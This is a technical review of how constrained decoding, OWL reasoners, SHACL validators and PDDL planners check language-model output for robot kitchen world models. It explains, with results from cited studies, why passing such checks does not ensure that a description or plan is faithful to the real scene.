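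*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses attribute grammars, in which every symbol carries extra values and rules pass those values along. One such value is a table of declared names and their types. In the kitchen example, `cup1 type Object` would add cup1 to the table as an Object. When the model later reaches `act1 actsOn`, the program looks up act1, finds a PickUp and permits only the names that the table lists as Objects. The program also inserts placeholders for the parts not yet written and turns the whole partial text into logical formulas. A solver then determines whether any way of filling the placeholders would satisfy the formulas.

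This method can express much harder rules, for example that a C program never divides by zero, but it is slow. Maghera and colleagues gave the solver five seconds per check, and 21.7–25.4% of checks timed out. Treating a timeout as a rejection keeps the system sound but blocks some permitted outputs. Maghera and colleagues treated it as an acceptance, which leaves the text without a guarantee until a later check succeeds, and they had no way to go back if that check failed. The kitchen's rules are far simpler than those for C, so a lookup in the table of names would probably be enough, without a solver.

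### How masking changes the model's choices

Masking does not give the same outputs as letting the model write freely and keeping only the permitted results. Suppose the cup is in the sink, but the developer's grammar lists only shelf1 and table1 as places. The model can begin its next line in two ways:

- A: `cup1 hasLocation`, with probability 0.9. The model would then write `sink1` 99% of the time, so only 1% of continuations are permitted.
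- B: `cup1 type`, with probability 0.1. All continuations are permitted.

Both beginnings are completable, so masking leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. After A, the program blocks `sink1`, and the shelf and the table share all the probability. Nine times out of ten, the model therefore writes that the cup is somewhere it is not. If the developer instead let the model write freely and threw away every line that broke the rules, the share of A among the remaining lines would be

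P(A | permitted) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.08.

According to the general formula given by Reddy and colleagues, masking divides the probability of each permitted output by the product of the feasible masses at each step. For A the masses are 1 and 0.01, so masking makes its permitted lines 100 times more probable. The probabilities of B's permitted lines don't change.

Discarding lines that aren't permitted gives the right proportions, but here it would discard 89% of the attempts, and usually more with longer outputs. A decoder can get the same result by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that a permitted output will follow. In the example, the model would then usually leave out the cup's location instead of stating a false one. Computing this chance exactly would require summing over all possible continuations. Ctrl-G, which *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun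 and colleagues, 2026) builds on, estimates it with a much simpler statistical model. The estimate is still zero wherever no permitted output can follow, so errors in it affect quality but not the guarantee. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to work under a grammar. On three tasks, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over masking that always takes the most probable permitted token.

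### Valid outputs with wrong answers

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling functions. Each output had to fit a schema, a description of the required fields and their types. Without masking, two Llama models each produced valid outputs on 11 tasks, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini each on 13, and Qwen3-4B on all 14. With masking, all five models produced valid outputs on every task. Accuracy mostly rose too. On the receipt task, two models had written prices as text, and when masking forced them to write numbers, the numbers were correct. XGrammar, the faster of the two masking tools tested, slowed generation by less than 4%.

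Masking did not add what a model had left out. One task needed two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search, with or without masking, and the schema accepted this because it required just one call. Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls with XGrammar and received full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Masking can lower accuracy on tasks that need some working out. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models of under 2 billion parameters on short problems, including arithmetic and logic. When the prompt only asked for JSON, a common format for structured data, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% had the right answer. When masking enforced a schema with room only for the answer, 100% were valid and 11.0% were right. Software can use only outputs that are both valid and right, and the share of these was almost the same, at 12.0%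 with the prompt alone and 11.0% with masking. However, the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a format check can't catch those errors.

The loss was much clearer in a test with 200 calendar requests. Qwen2.5-1.5B produced valid outputs every time with both methods, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with masking. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. For one 30-minute meeting, the model wrote 180 minutes. So many errors in one field suggest a problem specific to that field more than a general loss of ability. SmolLM2, however, did better with masking on the short problems because it wrote JSON so poorly without it.

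Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". In a smaller comparison of four models, 40.7% of answers were right when the models solved the problem first and put the answer into the schema afterwards, compared with 26.8% when they had to use the schema from the start. Reddy and colleagues arrived at the same remedy. In their method, *draft-conditioned decoding*, a model writes an unconstrained draft, and masking then applies to a second output written with the draft in view. These are some of their results on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems:

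| Model size (parameters) | Plain prompt, no masking | Prompt describes the format, no masking | Same prompt, with masking | Draft first, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the format in the prompt lowered performance only slightly. Masking lowered it a lot, and the draft recovered only part of the loss. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss to low feasible mass. However, their example schema has only one field, for the final answer, so masking also prevents the model from writing out its working. A draft addresses both problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one matters. In either case, developers can use the same remedy, which is to let the model write a draft before masking its output.

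### Do large models lose accuracy too?

Neither study tested models large enough to answer this. Ray tested nothing above 3 billion parameters and warns that the results do not establish a scaling law, and the largest model that Reddy and colleagues tested had 14 billion. Within that range, the gain from drafting first did not shrink steadily with size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 24 points for the smallest model and 9 for the largest, but on MATH500 the largest model still gained 11.

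The loss may be smaller in the strongest current models. They follow format instructions more reliably, which raises the feasible mass. Many also reason at length before answering, and this reasoning can serve as a draft if the constraint applies only to the final answer. Both points are plausible but still need testing. The results for small models still matter for robots, which may have to run their models on their own hardware.

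### Masking robot plans

*ORDER* (2026) reports the same problem with behavior trees, a format for robot control programs. When a complete grammar constrained every step, a small fine-tuned model produced trees that compiled but did not do what the task required. Setting only the opening of the output in advance worked better.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues' study of robot plans is the most informative because it separates rules about format from rules about actions. Their system, Meta-Ctrl, uses two automata, simple machines that track a current state and the steps allowed from it. One reads tokens and enforces the format. The other reads whole actions such as OPEN(dishwasher), tracks facts such as whether the dishwasher is open, and enforces preconditions, order and the goal. For a typical task, the two automata together have 57,000 states and need 1.6 gigabytes of memory, whereas a single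 automaton covering both sets of rules would have about 350 million states and need 107 terabytes.

They ran Llama 3 8B on 342 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator:

| Method | Plans that ran to the end | Plans that achieved the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Model without constraints | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Masking for format only | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| Masking for format and actions | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| Meta-Ctrl (the same rules, with lookahead) | 97.7% | 90.4% |
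| Search with the same rules, no language model | 93.1% | 83.8% |

With masking for format only, the model tended toward the shortest well-formed plan, which ran without errors and achieved nothing. A test that checked only whether plans ran would have rated these plans highly. Lookahead, which weights each choice by what can still follow it, scored nearly nine points higher than plain masking under identical rules, so the distortion described above lowers performance in practice.

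A search that used no language model (last row) achieved 83.8% of the goals, so most of the improvement came from the rules that the researchers had encoded, which include the goal. On one set of tasks from another benchmark, BEHAVIOR, the search scored 52% and Meta-Ctrl scored 36%.

The rules were harder to obtain in BEHAVIOR, where the prompts contained enough information to encode only 24% of the preconditions, compared with 82% in VirtualHome. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled the gap with a few general rules and the benchmark's published taxonomy of objects, which does some of what an ontology would do. On the action tasks, the share of plans that ran rose from 16% to 89%, but the share that achieved the goal rose only from 10% to 34%. Some of the rules were too strict and rejected 17% of the benchmark's own correct plans. When the rules make a task look impossible, the system enforces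 only the format, so the guarantee for those plans is much weaker.

The researchers also tried three tasks on a real robot arm, 20 times each. All 60 of Meta-Ctrl's plans satisfied the rules, and the arm completed 51 of the runs. With the unconstrained model, three plans satisfied the rules and the arm completed two runs. Meta-Ctrl's nine failures came from perception or from the movement itself. Yidou-Weng and colleagues say that the guarantee applies to the robot's estimate of its state, which may be wrong.

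In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) derive the mask from a PDDL description of the actions. After each action, they update the state and recompute the permitted actions. Every plan is then executable according to the description, but it may still miss the goal. In ALFWorld, a simulator with longer household tasks, Qwen3.5-27B succeeded on 15.4% of tasks with neither masking nor search, 32.3% with masking alone, 29.2% with a search over many candidate plans alone, and 95.5% with both. In VirtualHome, where plans are shorter, masking alone reached 98.5%.

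Most of the remaining failures happened before planning began, while a vision-language model was identifying what was in the scene. For example, it sometimes missed a fork that blended into the tabletop, so the planner could not include the fork in its plan.

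## What does passing a validator or a reasoner prove?

If a graph passes an OWL reasoner, its facts and the ontology's rules could all be true together. If it passes a SHACL validator, the parts that the validator's rules cover have the required structure. Both results are useful to programs that read the graph, but neither check compares the graph with the kitchen it describes. *Bridging Bots* includes an action plan by OpenAI's o1 that meets every rule the researchers wrote for such plans but doesn't specify where the robot should put the jam.

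### A jar of jam inside a bottle

Suppose a jar of jam and a bottle stand side by side on a shelf, and a model describes them like this:

```
shelf1    type          Location
bottle1   type          Object
bottle1   hasLocation   shelf1
jam1      type          Object
jam1      hasLocation   bottle1
```

The last triple is a mistake. In the small kitchen ontology, the range of *hasLocation* is Location. An OWL reasoner uses this rule to infer types rather than to check them, so it concludes from the triple that bottle1 is a Location. This inference alone is not an error, because an individual can belong to several classes. The reasoner finds a contradiction only because the ontology also declares that nothing is both an Object and a Location. Without that declaration, or if the model had given bottle1 no type, the reasoner would infer that the bottle is a Location and report no error.

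When a reasoner does find a contradiction, it can often list a smallest set of conflicting statements. Here there are four:

- jam1 has the location bottle1.
- *hasLocation* runs to a Location.
- bottle1 is an Object.
- Nothing is both an Object and a Location.

If a reasoner finds a set of statements inconsistent, at least one of them must be false, though logic alone does not determine which. Passing the consistency check proves less, since it does not show whether any particular statement is true.

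A SHACL validator works from *shapes*, each of which selects some nodes and lists constraints on them. A shape for the kitchen could be:

```
ObjectShape  a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass  Object ;
    sh:property [ sh:path      hasLocation ;
                  sh:minCount  1 ;
                  sh:maxCount  1 ;
                  sh:class     Location ] .
```

The shape applies to every Object and requires each one to have exactly one location, which must belong to the class Location. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft that updates the 2017 standard, calls the nodes a shape applies to its *target*. The validator tests each of these nodes against each constraint and reports the failures, usually with the relation and the value that caused them. For jam1, it would report that bottle1 is not a Location. It would report the same thing if bottle1 had no type, because the validator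 looks up types and does not infer them from the range rule.

The result can change if the reasoner runs first and the validator checks the graph with the added facts, as the W3C draft allows. If bottle1 has no type, the reasoner adds that it is a Location, and the shape then accepts the triple it would otherwise have rejected. The validator can also reject a correct description if the model gives shelf1 the more specific class Shelf and nobody has supplied the validator with the fact that every Shelf is a Location.

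### Open and closed worlds

The two tools also treat missing facts differently. OWL follows the *open-world* reading, in which a fact missing from the graph is unknown. An article from netidee, an Austrian funding program for internet projects, gives the example of a database of horses, which has to stop at some ancestor even though that ancestor also had parents. On the *closed-world* reading, a fact missing from the graph is false. SHACL's counting constraints work this way, so they count only the locations that are in the graph.

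Suppose the OWL ontology, like the shape above, requires exactly one location for every Object. The tools then give these results:

| Content of the graph | OWL reasoner | SHACL validator |
|---|---|---|
| jam1 in bottle1, which has no type | infers that bottle1 is a Location | violation |
| jam1 with no location | infers that jam1 has some unknown location | violation |
| jam1 on both shelf1 and table1 | infers that shelf1 and table1 are the same place | violation |
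| cup1 on shelf1, while the real cup is in the sink | no contradiction | no violation |
| nothing | no contradiction | no violation |

In the third row, the reasoner reports a conflict only if the developer has declared that shelf1 and table1 are different places, because OWL allows one thing to have two names.

A robot needs both open-world and closed-world reasoning. Its camera covers only part of the kitchen, so a knife that is not in the graph may well exist. But PDDL planners normally treat every fact missing from the initial state as false, so they plan as if there were no knife. An open-world check can therefore accept a graph with a missing fact, treating the fact as unknown, and the planner can then treat it as false.

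### Why an empty graph passes

W3C defines the result of validating a graph G as a union:

results(G) = ⋃ results(n, s), over every shape s and every node n in the target of s

The graph conforms if this set is empty. In an empty graph no node is an Object, so ObjectShape has nothing to test and cannot fail. The same happens if a model puts every individual in a class that no shape covers. A developer can prevent this by writing a shape that targets a named node, such as kitchen1, and requires it to contain at least one thing. According to the draft, a target need not exist in the graph, so this shape fails on an empty graph.

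Extra relations can pass as well. If a model writes `cup1 hasLocation shelf1` and adds `cup1 isOn table1`, ObjectShape ignores the second triple because it has no constraint on *isOn*. To reject it, the developer has to mark the shape as closed, which forbids all relations the shape does not list. A reasoner treats *isOn* as one more relation without any rules. Compliance with the vocabulary therefore needs its own check, which is why Martorana and colleagues measured it separately.

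Empty targets can also distort published scores. Cotti and colleagues, whose OntoLogX system turns security logs into graphs, report a violation ratio of 0.000 for models that produced no graphs, which looks like a perfect score. Martorana and colleagues instead left the SHACL score blank for graphs that contained no OntoBOT terms. In another OntoLogX test, Mistral Large received similar examples but no enforced output format. The evaluation recorded a graph for every log and no violations, yet the F1 score was 0.001. (F1 combines the share of a graph's triples that are correct with the share of the correct triples that the graph contains, and 1 is perfect.) Cotti and colleagues mention that Mistral tended to write syntactically invalid graphs, so the shapes probably had nothing to test.

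### A plan without destinations

For the tidying task in *Bridging Bots*, o1 wrote a plan of 14 actions directly from the images:

1. Pick up the jam.
2. Open the fridge.
3. Put down the jam.
4. Pick up the water bottle.
5. Put down the water bottle.
6. Close the fridge.
7. Pick up the cereal.
8. Open the cabinet.
9. Put down the cereal.
10. Pick up the plates.
11. Put down the plates.
12. Pick up the pot.
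13. Put down the pot.
14. Close the cabinet.

The graph does not specify where the robot should put each object. Each put-down action is linked only to the robot, the object, an affordance and the neighboring actions, so no triple connects action 3, putting down the jam, to the fridge. A person will assume that the jam and the water go into the fridge and everything else into the cabinet. But a robot that picks up the jam, opens the fridge and sets the jam back on the countertop has carried out the first three actions exactly as written. If the fridge, the cabinet, the countertop and the table are all possible places, the five objects can end up in 4⁵ = 1,024 arrangements that fit the plan.

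The shapes that Martorana and colleagues wrote for action graphs allow all of this. They require a workflow to have at least one action, and every action to have at least one affordance and at least one thing it acts on. The o1 graph meets these requirements. Another clause mentions the relations *precedes* and *follows* but doesn't constrain them, so no graph can fail it. If it did constrain them, it might have caught a mistake in the o1 graph, which uses OntoBOT's prefix for *precedes* where the clause uses DUL's.

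The shapes also don't limit what an action can act on, so the plan would still pass if all 14 actions acted on the robot itself. It would also pass if it stopped after action 1, with the jam in the gripper.

A graph can also fail these rules for reasons that have little to do with the kitchen. Llama 4 Maverick's description sensibly gives the countertop the affordance Holding. But the shape for components requires an *instance* of a class such as Holding, and the description uses the class itself. By W3C's definitions this is a violation, unless the data given to the validator also list Holding as an instance of one of the permitted classes.

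### Sending errors back to the model

When a check fails, many systems put the report in a prompt, have the model correct its output, and repeat the check until no errors remain or they reach a limit. Cotti and colleagues check the syntax first, then the SHACL shapes, then a few further conditions, such as whether the graph has exactly one node for the logged event. After three failed corrections, their system returns an empty graph. This is safe for a security database, but a robot's planner could treat an empty graph as meaning that the kitchen is empty.

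Beer, Klochko and d'Aquin (2026) use a loop of this kind in *Automatically Building and Updating a Knowledge Graph of MLIP Models* to catalog machine-learning models for materials science. One graph described the pretraining of a model called AlchemBERT without naming a dataset, although a shape required at least one. The repair model received the SHACL report and the original documents and added the missing dataset, *mp_2022*, after which the graph passed. The rule as Beer and colleagues describe it only sets a minimum number of datasets, so the graph would presumably have passed with a different dataset too. The repair model needed the documents to find the right one. A robot's repair model would similarly need the camera images as well as the error report.

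Beer and colleagues acknowledge that a graph without violations may still be incomplete or factually wrong. They also ask the model for evidence for each extracted value, such as a quotation or table number, and store it with the fact so a person can check it.

A reasoner can take the validator's place in the loop. Monti, Kutz and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Black-Box Language Models with Ontologies*, propose translating a model's answer a into logic and testing whether it is consistent with the knowledge base KB:

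KB ∪ {a} ⊨ ⊥ ?

The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction. If one follows, the program extracts a smallest set of conflicting statements, like the four about the jam, translates it into ordinary English and sends it to the model as an objection. Monti and colleagues present this as a roadmap, without experiments. They note that models of the time handled negation poorly, which would make such objections hard to use. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning* (2025) describes the same loop with an existing reasoner, HermiT.

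### Does repair make the content more accurate?

In the OntoLogX experiments it hardly did, except for models that had trouble producing a graph at all. Cotti and colleagues compared the output for 50 log entries with graphs made by hand, and repeated each experiment ten times. These are the averages for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Setup | Constraints violated | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.8% | 0.283 |
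| Enforced output format | 1.2% | 0.602 |
| Enforced format and corrections | 0.9% | 0.604 |
| Retrieved examples only | 1.3% | 0.758 |
| Format, corrections and retrieved examples | 0.8% | 0.786 |

Adding corrections on top of the enforced format removed a quarter of the violations but raised F1 by only 0.002, less than the variation between runs. The first and last setups violated the same share of constraints, although the last was far more accurate, so the violation rate did not reflect the improvement. Nearly all of that improvement came from retrieved examples and the output format.

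Corrections mattered much more for Mistral Large, which produced no usable graphs with an enforced format alone. With corrections, it produced a usable graph for 94.8% of the logs and reached an F1 of 0.406. A repair loop is useful when the output is malformed, because the report identifies the fault and the model already has the information to fix it.

Skaperdas and colleagues had less success with repair when they had GPT-4o-mini revise its draft ontology of a cash machine under several policies. The unrepaired draft had an F1 of 0.477, while the best repair policy reached 0.343. In the best policy's run, the SHACL report listed no violations before the first repair or after the last, yet the number of classes that the draft used without declaring rose from 37 to 304. The stored graph grew from 219 to 1,378 triples, but after a reasoner processed it for scoring, it had 266 in every round,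 so the repairs seem to have added little but clutter. Each policy ran only once, with a small model from 2024, and a newer model would probably make tidier repairs. But the shapes would miss undeclared classes whichever model wrote the draft.

### Repairs that pass and are wrong

Several changes to the jam description would satisfy the validator:

| Repair | Passes the shape? | Resulting description |
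|---|---|---|
| Put jam1 on shelf1 | yes | correct |
| Declare a table1 and put jam1 on it | yes | jam in the wrong place |
| Change bottle1's class from Object to Location | yes | jam still inside the bottle |
| Delete every triple about jam1 | yes | no jam |

The change of class also passes the reasoner. Only an Object or an Appliance can have a location, and the bottle still has one. The bottle is now a Location, which cannot be an Object, so the reasoner infers that it is an Appliance. The ontology rightly allows something to be both an Appliance and a Location, because a fridge is both. As a result, the rules now allow a robot to open the bottle with the action meant for fridge doors.

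Deletion is even simpler, since a validator cannot test triples that are gone. If the loop's only goal is fewer errors, the model has no reason to prefer the first repair over the last. Developers can reduce the risk by forbidding deletions, comparing the graphs before and after each repair, or giving the repair model the source again, as Beer and colleagues do.

A third way to satisfy a checker is to add triples, which Skaperdas and colleagues also measured. Some of their policies also targeted 21 competency questions, which are yes-or-no queries that a good ontology for the cash machine should answer. The most aggressive policy passed 16 of them, compared with 11 for the plain draft, but its output had 2,380 triples and an F1 of 0.034. Each query tests whether the graph contains a certain pattern, so a large enough number of loosely related triples will match many of the queries.

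More detailed validation reports may help a model choose among possible repairs. The usual SHACL report covers only failures. *Evidence-Carrying Validation for Knowledge Graphs* (2026) presents Shifty, a validator that also records why a node passed and which triples supported the result. In its case study, evidence about passes and failures together helped to find missing metadata and select a repair that suited the domain. Such a record should also reveal clauses that pass without any supporting triple, like the one about action order in *Bridging Bots*.

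### One kitchen out of 4,096

A description that passes a check can still be false, because an ontology describes which arrangements of a kitchen are possible, not which one is actual. Take six objects (a cup, a plate, a pot, a book, jam and milk) and four places (a shelf, a table, a sink and a fridge). The rule that each object is in exactly one place allows 4⁶ = 4,096 layouts. A reasoner and a validator accept a description of any of them, but only one layout is true at any given moment.

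A 1998 account by Nicola Guarino, a researcher on formal ontology, explains why better rules cannot remove this problem. In logic, a model of a set of rules, or axioms, is a situation in which all of them hold. The *intended models* are those that fit the way people conceive of the domain. For Guarino, an ontology is a set of axioms whose models approximate the intended ones as well as possible. A poor ontology also admits unintended models, such as a kitchen in which a bottle is an Appliance, and better axioms can exclude these. But the intended models include every arrangement that people consider possible, with the cup on the shelf in some and in the sink in others. Even an ontology that matched them perfectly would allow all of these arrangements, and only an observation can show which one is actual.

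How much a pass tells a developer depends on how often the model's outputs pass anyway. If every true description passes, then

P(true | passes) = P(true) / P(passes).

A developer learns less from seeing a model's output pass when the model follows the ontology more closely. Suppose a model describes the kitchen correctly 70% of the time. If 90% of its descriptions pass, including all the correct ones, a description that passes has a 0.70/0.90 ≈ 78% chance of being correct. If constrained decoding makes every description pass and the model is still right 70% of the time, that chance is only 70%, the same as before the check.

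A graph can also pass validation when its names refer to the wrong objects. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem* by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to more symbols. An ontology also defines its terms through other terms. If a program swapped the names shelf1 and sink1 throughout a valid kitchen graph, the graph would still be valid, because the rules refer only to the class Location, but it would now record the cup in the wrong place. Perceptual grounding has to connect sink1 to the real sink.

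### What gets through

Descriptions that pass both checks can still be wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Example | What rules can do |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The graph has cup1 on the shelf, but the cup is in the sink. | exclude impossible locations only |
| Omission | A knife lies next to the cup, and the graph has no knife. | require details of things already in the graph, or of things the developer named in advance |
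| Invention | The graph has a second cup that does not exist. | limit the number of cups, if someone knows it |
| Wrong granularity | One individual stands for a stack of plates. | require a count or separate individuals, once the model has marked the stack as a group |
| Wrong action order | The robot picks up the jam before it opens the fridge. | enforce order, if the rules describe what each action needs and changes |

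The plan by o1 leaves out at least the destinations. Its granularity may also be wrong. Like Maverick's description, the plan treats *Plates* as a single Object, so it has one action for picking them all up, but a gripper that can hold only one plate needs several. Whether the order is wrong depends on the robot. One with two arms could open the fridge while holding the jam, but many one-armed robots would have to put the jam down first.

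Affordances do not determine the order of actions either. In the paper that introduces OntoBOT, Martorana and colleagues use the example of fetching a spoon from a drawer, which requires the drawer to be openable and the spoon graspable. A drawer is openable whether it is open or closed, so a plan that grasps the spoon before opening the drawer requires the same affordances.

To find false facts and inventions, a developer has to compare the graph with the kitchen itself, using a camera image, a second sensor or, in a simulator, the recorded positions. Omissions are harder to find, because checking every triple against the camera image won't reveal a knife that has no triple. Someone has to go through the scene and look for anything missing from the graph.

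### Would richer rules close the gap?

Stronger rules would catch some of these errors. A developer could add a *destination* relation to the kitchen ontology and require every PutDown to have exactly one destination, which must be a Location. The o1 plan would then fail. This would be a good rule, since a robot always has to put an object down somewhere. But a repair loop could still get the plan to pass with the jam in the sink, because the rule only ensures that the plan has a destination, and the model still has to choose the right one.

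Rules about where things belong exclude more layouts. If only the jam and the milk may be in the fridge, 4² × 3⁴ = 1,296 of the 4,096 layouts remain. Adding a rule that the milk must be in the fridge leaves 324. A description that wrongly puts the milk in the sink would now fail the check. But so would a correct description of a kitchen where someone left the milk on the table, which is the kind of situation a tidying robot is meant to handle. A repair loop would push the model to write that the milk is in the fridge, and the robot would then leave the milk on the table.

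The developer can avoid this by separating rules about what is possible from rules about what is usual. SHACL supports this by letting each shape have a severity of Violation, Warning or Info. By default, a result at any of these levels makes the graph fail validation, but the W3C draft allows validators to let users choose which levels do. If a shape gives only a warning about milk outside the fridge, the robot could look again and keep the description if the milk really is on the table.

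Cotti and colleagues' results do not clearly support their suggestion that stricter constraints make graphs more precise but less complete. They had a language model score how much of each log's meaning Qwen3 Coder's graph captured. That score rose from 0.912 to 0.931 when they added corrections to the enforced format. It fell to 0.787 only when they also added retrieved examples, which raised F1 from 0.458 to 0.717. Any trade-off therefore came with the examples rather than with stricter checking.

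Someone also has to write the rules, and mistakes in them are easy to miss. The clause about action order in *Bridging Bots* looks like a safeguard, but it can never fail, so it catches no errors. Rules can also be too strict, as some were in the Meta-Ctrl experiments. Before relying on a set of shapes, a developer can test it with deliberately broken graphs that should fail and with true descriptions of unusual kitchens that should pass.

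## How often is a valid world model also a faithful one?

In 2024, a planner could solve 94.4% of the planning problems that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote from short descriptions, but only 24.8% of the problems matched the task described. On problems of the same kind, the best models of 2026 are almost always right. The gap between valid and faithful output is still wide when a model has to choose which people, options and outcomes to include. In one set of games, 134 of 135 outputs passed a strict formal check, but only 28 matched the intended game exactly.

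### Planetarium and what counts as a match

The 2024 figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that pairs 145,918 short texts with correct PDDL problems from three standard domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A language model received a text and the domain's predicates and actions, and had to write the objects, the initial state and the goal. Nearly all the problems GPT-4o wrote could be solved, but they often described a different task from the one in the text.

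To score the outputs, Zuo and colleagues needed a test that ignores harmless differences. They call two problems with the same actions equivalent if a one-to-one renaming f turns one into the other:

f(I₁) = I₂ and f(G₁) = G₂

I is the initial state, and G is the set of all states that satisfy the goal. The goal is the harder part because the same goal can be written in many ways. If there are only two blocks, "b1 is on b2" already implies that b2 is on the table, that nothing is on b1 and that the robot's hand is empty. The program therefore adds every fact that must hold whenever the goal does. It then represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the two graphs have the same structure. The benchmark covers only three domains because Zuo and colleagues had to work out an efficient way to add the implied facts for each one.

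This test, like a validator, cannot detect swapped names. If no fact distinguishes two shelves, the test treats a problem with the cup on shelf2 as equivalent to one with the cup on shelf1.

Some of GPT-4o's failures were vocabulary errors. The blocks and balls domains in the benchmark have no object types, but models kept adding them, probably because many published versions of these domains do have types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types.

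### Results since 2024

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on samples of about 60 problems. A parser, a planner and a language model acting as critic checked each output, and the model could make up to two repairs. These are the results without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Problems | Solvable | Equivalent to the reference | Strict match |
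|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Planetarium | 65.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Planetarium | 100% | 93.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Planetarium | 100% | 100% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | with numbers or durations | 55.0% | no test exists | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | with numbers or durations | 100% | no test exists | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | with numbers or durations | 96.6% | no test exists | 25.0% |

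A strict match requires the same objects, facts, goal and quantity to optimize. Names may differ, but a fact that is stated in one problem and only implied in the other counts as a mismatch. All of Opus 4.7's Planetarium problems were equivalent to their references, yet almost a quarter failed the strict match, so a problem can fail it and still be correct. The 25.0% in the last row is therefore a lower bound on the share of faithful problems. Rosa and colleagues also found real errors in these harder problems, such as missing starting values and missing instructions on what to minimize. A robot given such a description could reach its goal but use far too much fuel.

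Some of the references are unusable. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that 3,086 of Planetarium's floor-tile texts, or half, contradict the PDDL they are paired with. Because of these contradictions, a model could get at most 242 of the 300 problems in their sample right (80.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 239 right (79.7%). The faults affect about 19% of Planetarium's test set, so they account for only a small part of GPT-4o's low score in 2024. Rosa and colleagues' sample must have contained hardly any of the faulty texts, since Opus 4.7 matched every reference in it.

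Models also do well when they have to write only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six models from 2025 a domain, a list of objects and a goal in everyday English, of the kind a video game tester might write. The models were right in 92–96% of 90 cases. In half of the cases, the domain could not express the goal, and the right answer was to say so. A program that always refused would therefore have scored 50%, and nobody checked the reasons the models gave for refusing. The most common error was to write a goal when the model should have refused, which each model did in two to four of those 45 cases.

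These figures differ mainly because some tasks leave more to the model than others. Balyo and colleagues supplied everything except the goal. In Planetarium, the model must also write the objects and the initial state. In other tests, it must write the predicates and actions too, though often with help. According to *PDDLCoder* (2026), the benchmark Text2World gives models descriptions of the predicates and does not test whether the resulting plans work in the target environment. Scoring also affects the figures. Balyo and colleagues had an expert review every goal that differed from their references, so a correct goal in an unusual form still counted.

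### Does planner feedback help?

Planner feedback makes more problems solvable but does little for faithfulness. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on problems from 13 domains, then added up to five rounds of planner feedback. They measured solvability among the outputs that parsed, as well as fact overlap, which is the number of facts the output and the reference share divided by the number that appear in either.

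| Model | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | solvable | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| | fact overlap | 52.9% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | solvable | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| | fact overlap | 61.5% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | solvable | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |
| | fact overlap | 39.9% | 29.2% | 31.5% |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in the first two models but made GPT-OSS-20B worse. Feedback then restored GPT-OSS-20B's solvability to its original level, though its overlap with the reference stayed well below where it started.

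In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a model describes a delivery but leaves out the road between two places, so the planner finds no route, and the feedback leads the model to add the road. That road exists, but adding a road would make the delivery possible even if the text mentioned none, and the planner cannot check whether it did.

Rosa and colleagues found that repairs sometimes moved problems further from the reference. On three further domains, GPT-4.1-mini's repairs raised the share of problems that passed all the automatic checks from 40.0% to 41.7%, but lowered the share that strictly matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. GPT-5.5's repairs did not reduce strict matches.

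Once a problem is solvable, the planner has no more errors to report, so developers often ask a language model to review the output instead. Vaccarino and colleagues found that this can make the outputs worse. Across planning, logic and scheduling-type problems, repairs based on a model's own review broke 11.8% of the outputs that had been correct, and on Planetarium they lowered Sonnet 4.6's score by 9.4 points. Vaccarino and colleagues then replaced the review with fixed checks, such as comparing the number of objects stated in the text with the number declared, and kept a repair only if it reduced the number of detected faults. These repairs broke 1.3% of correct outputs, but they fixed few planning problems because a solvable problem that differs from the text often passes such checks.

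### Running each model's plans in the other

If a language model writes the actions as well as the problem, its predicates may differ from those of the reference, which makes it difficult to compare facts. A developer can compare behavior instead. In *SPAR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for 30 drone domains, with tasks such as delivery and watering plants. They ran plans made with the generated domain in the reference domain, a test they call feasibility. They also ran the reference plans in the generated domain, a test they call interpretability.

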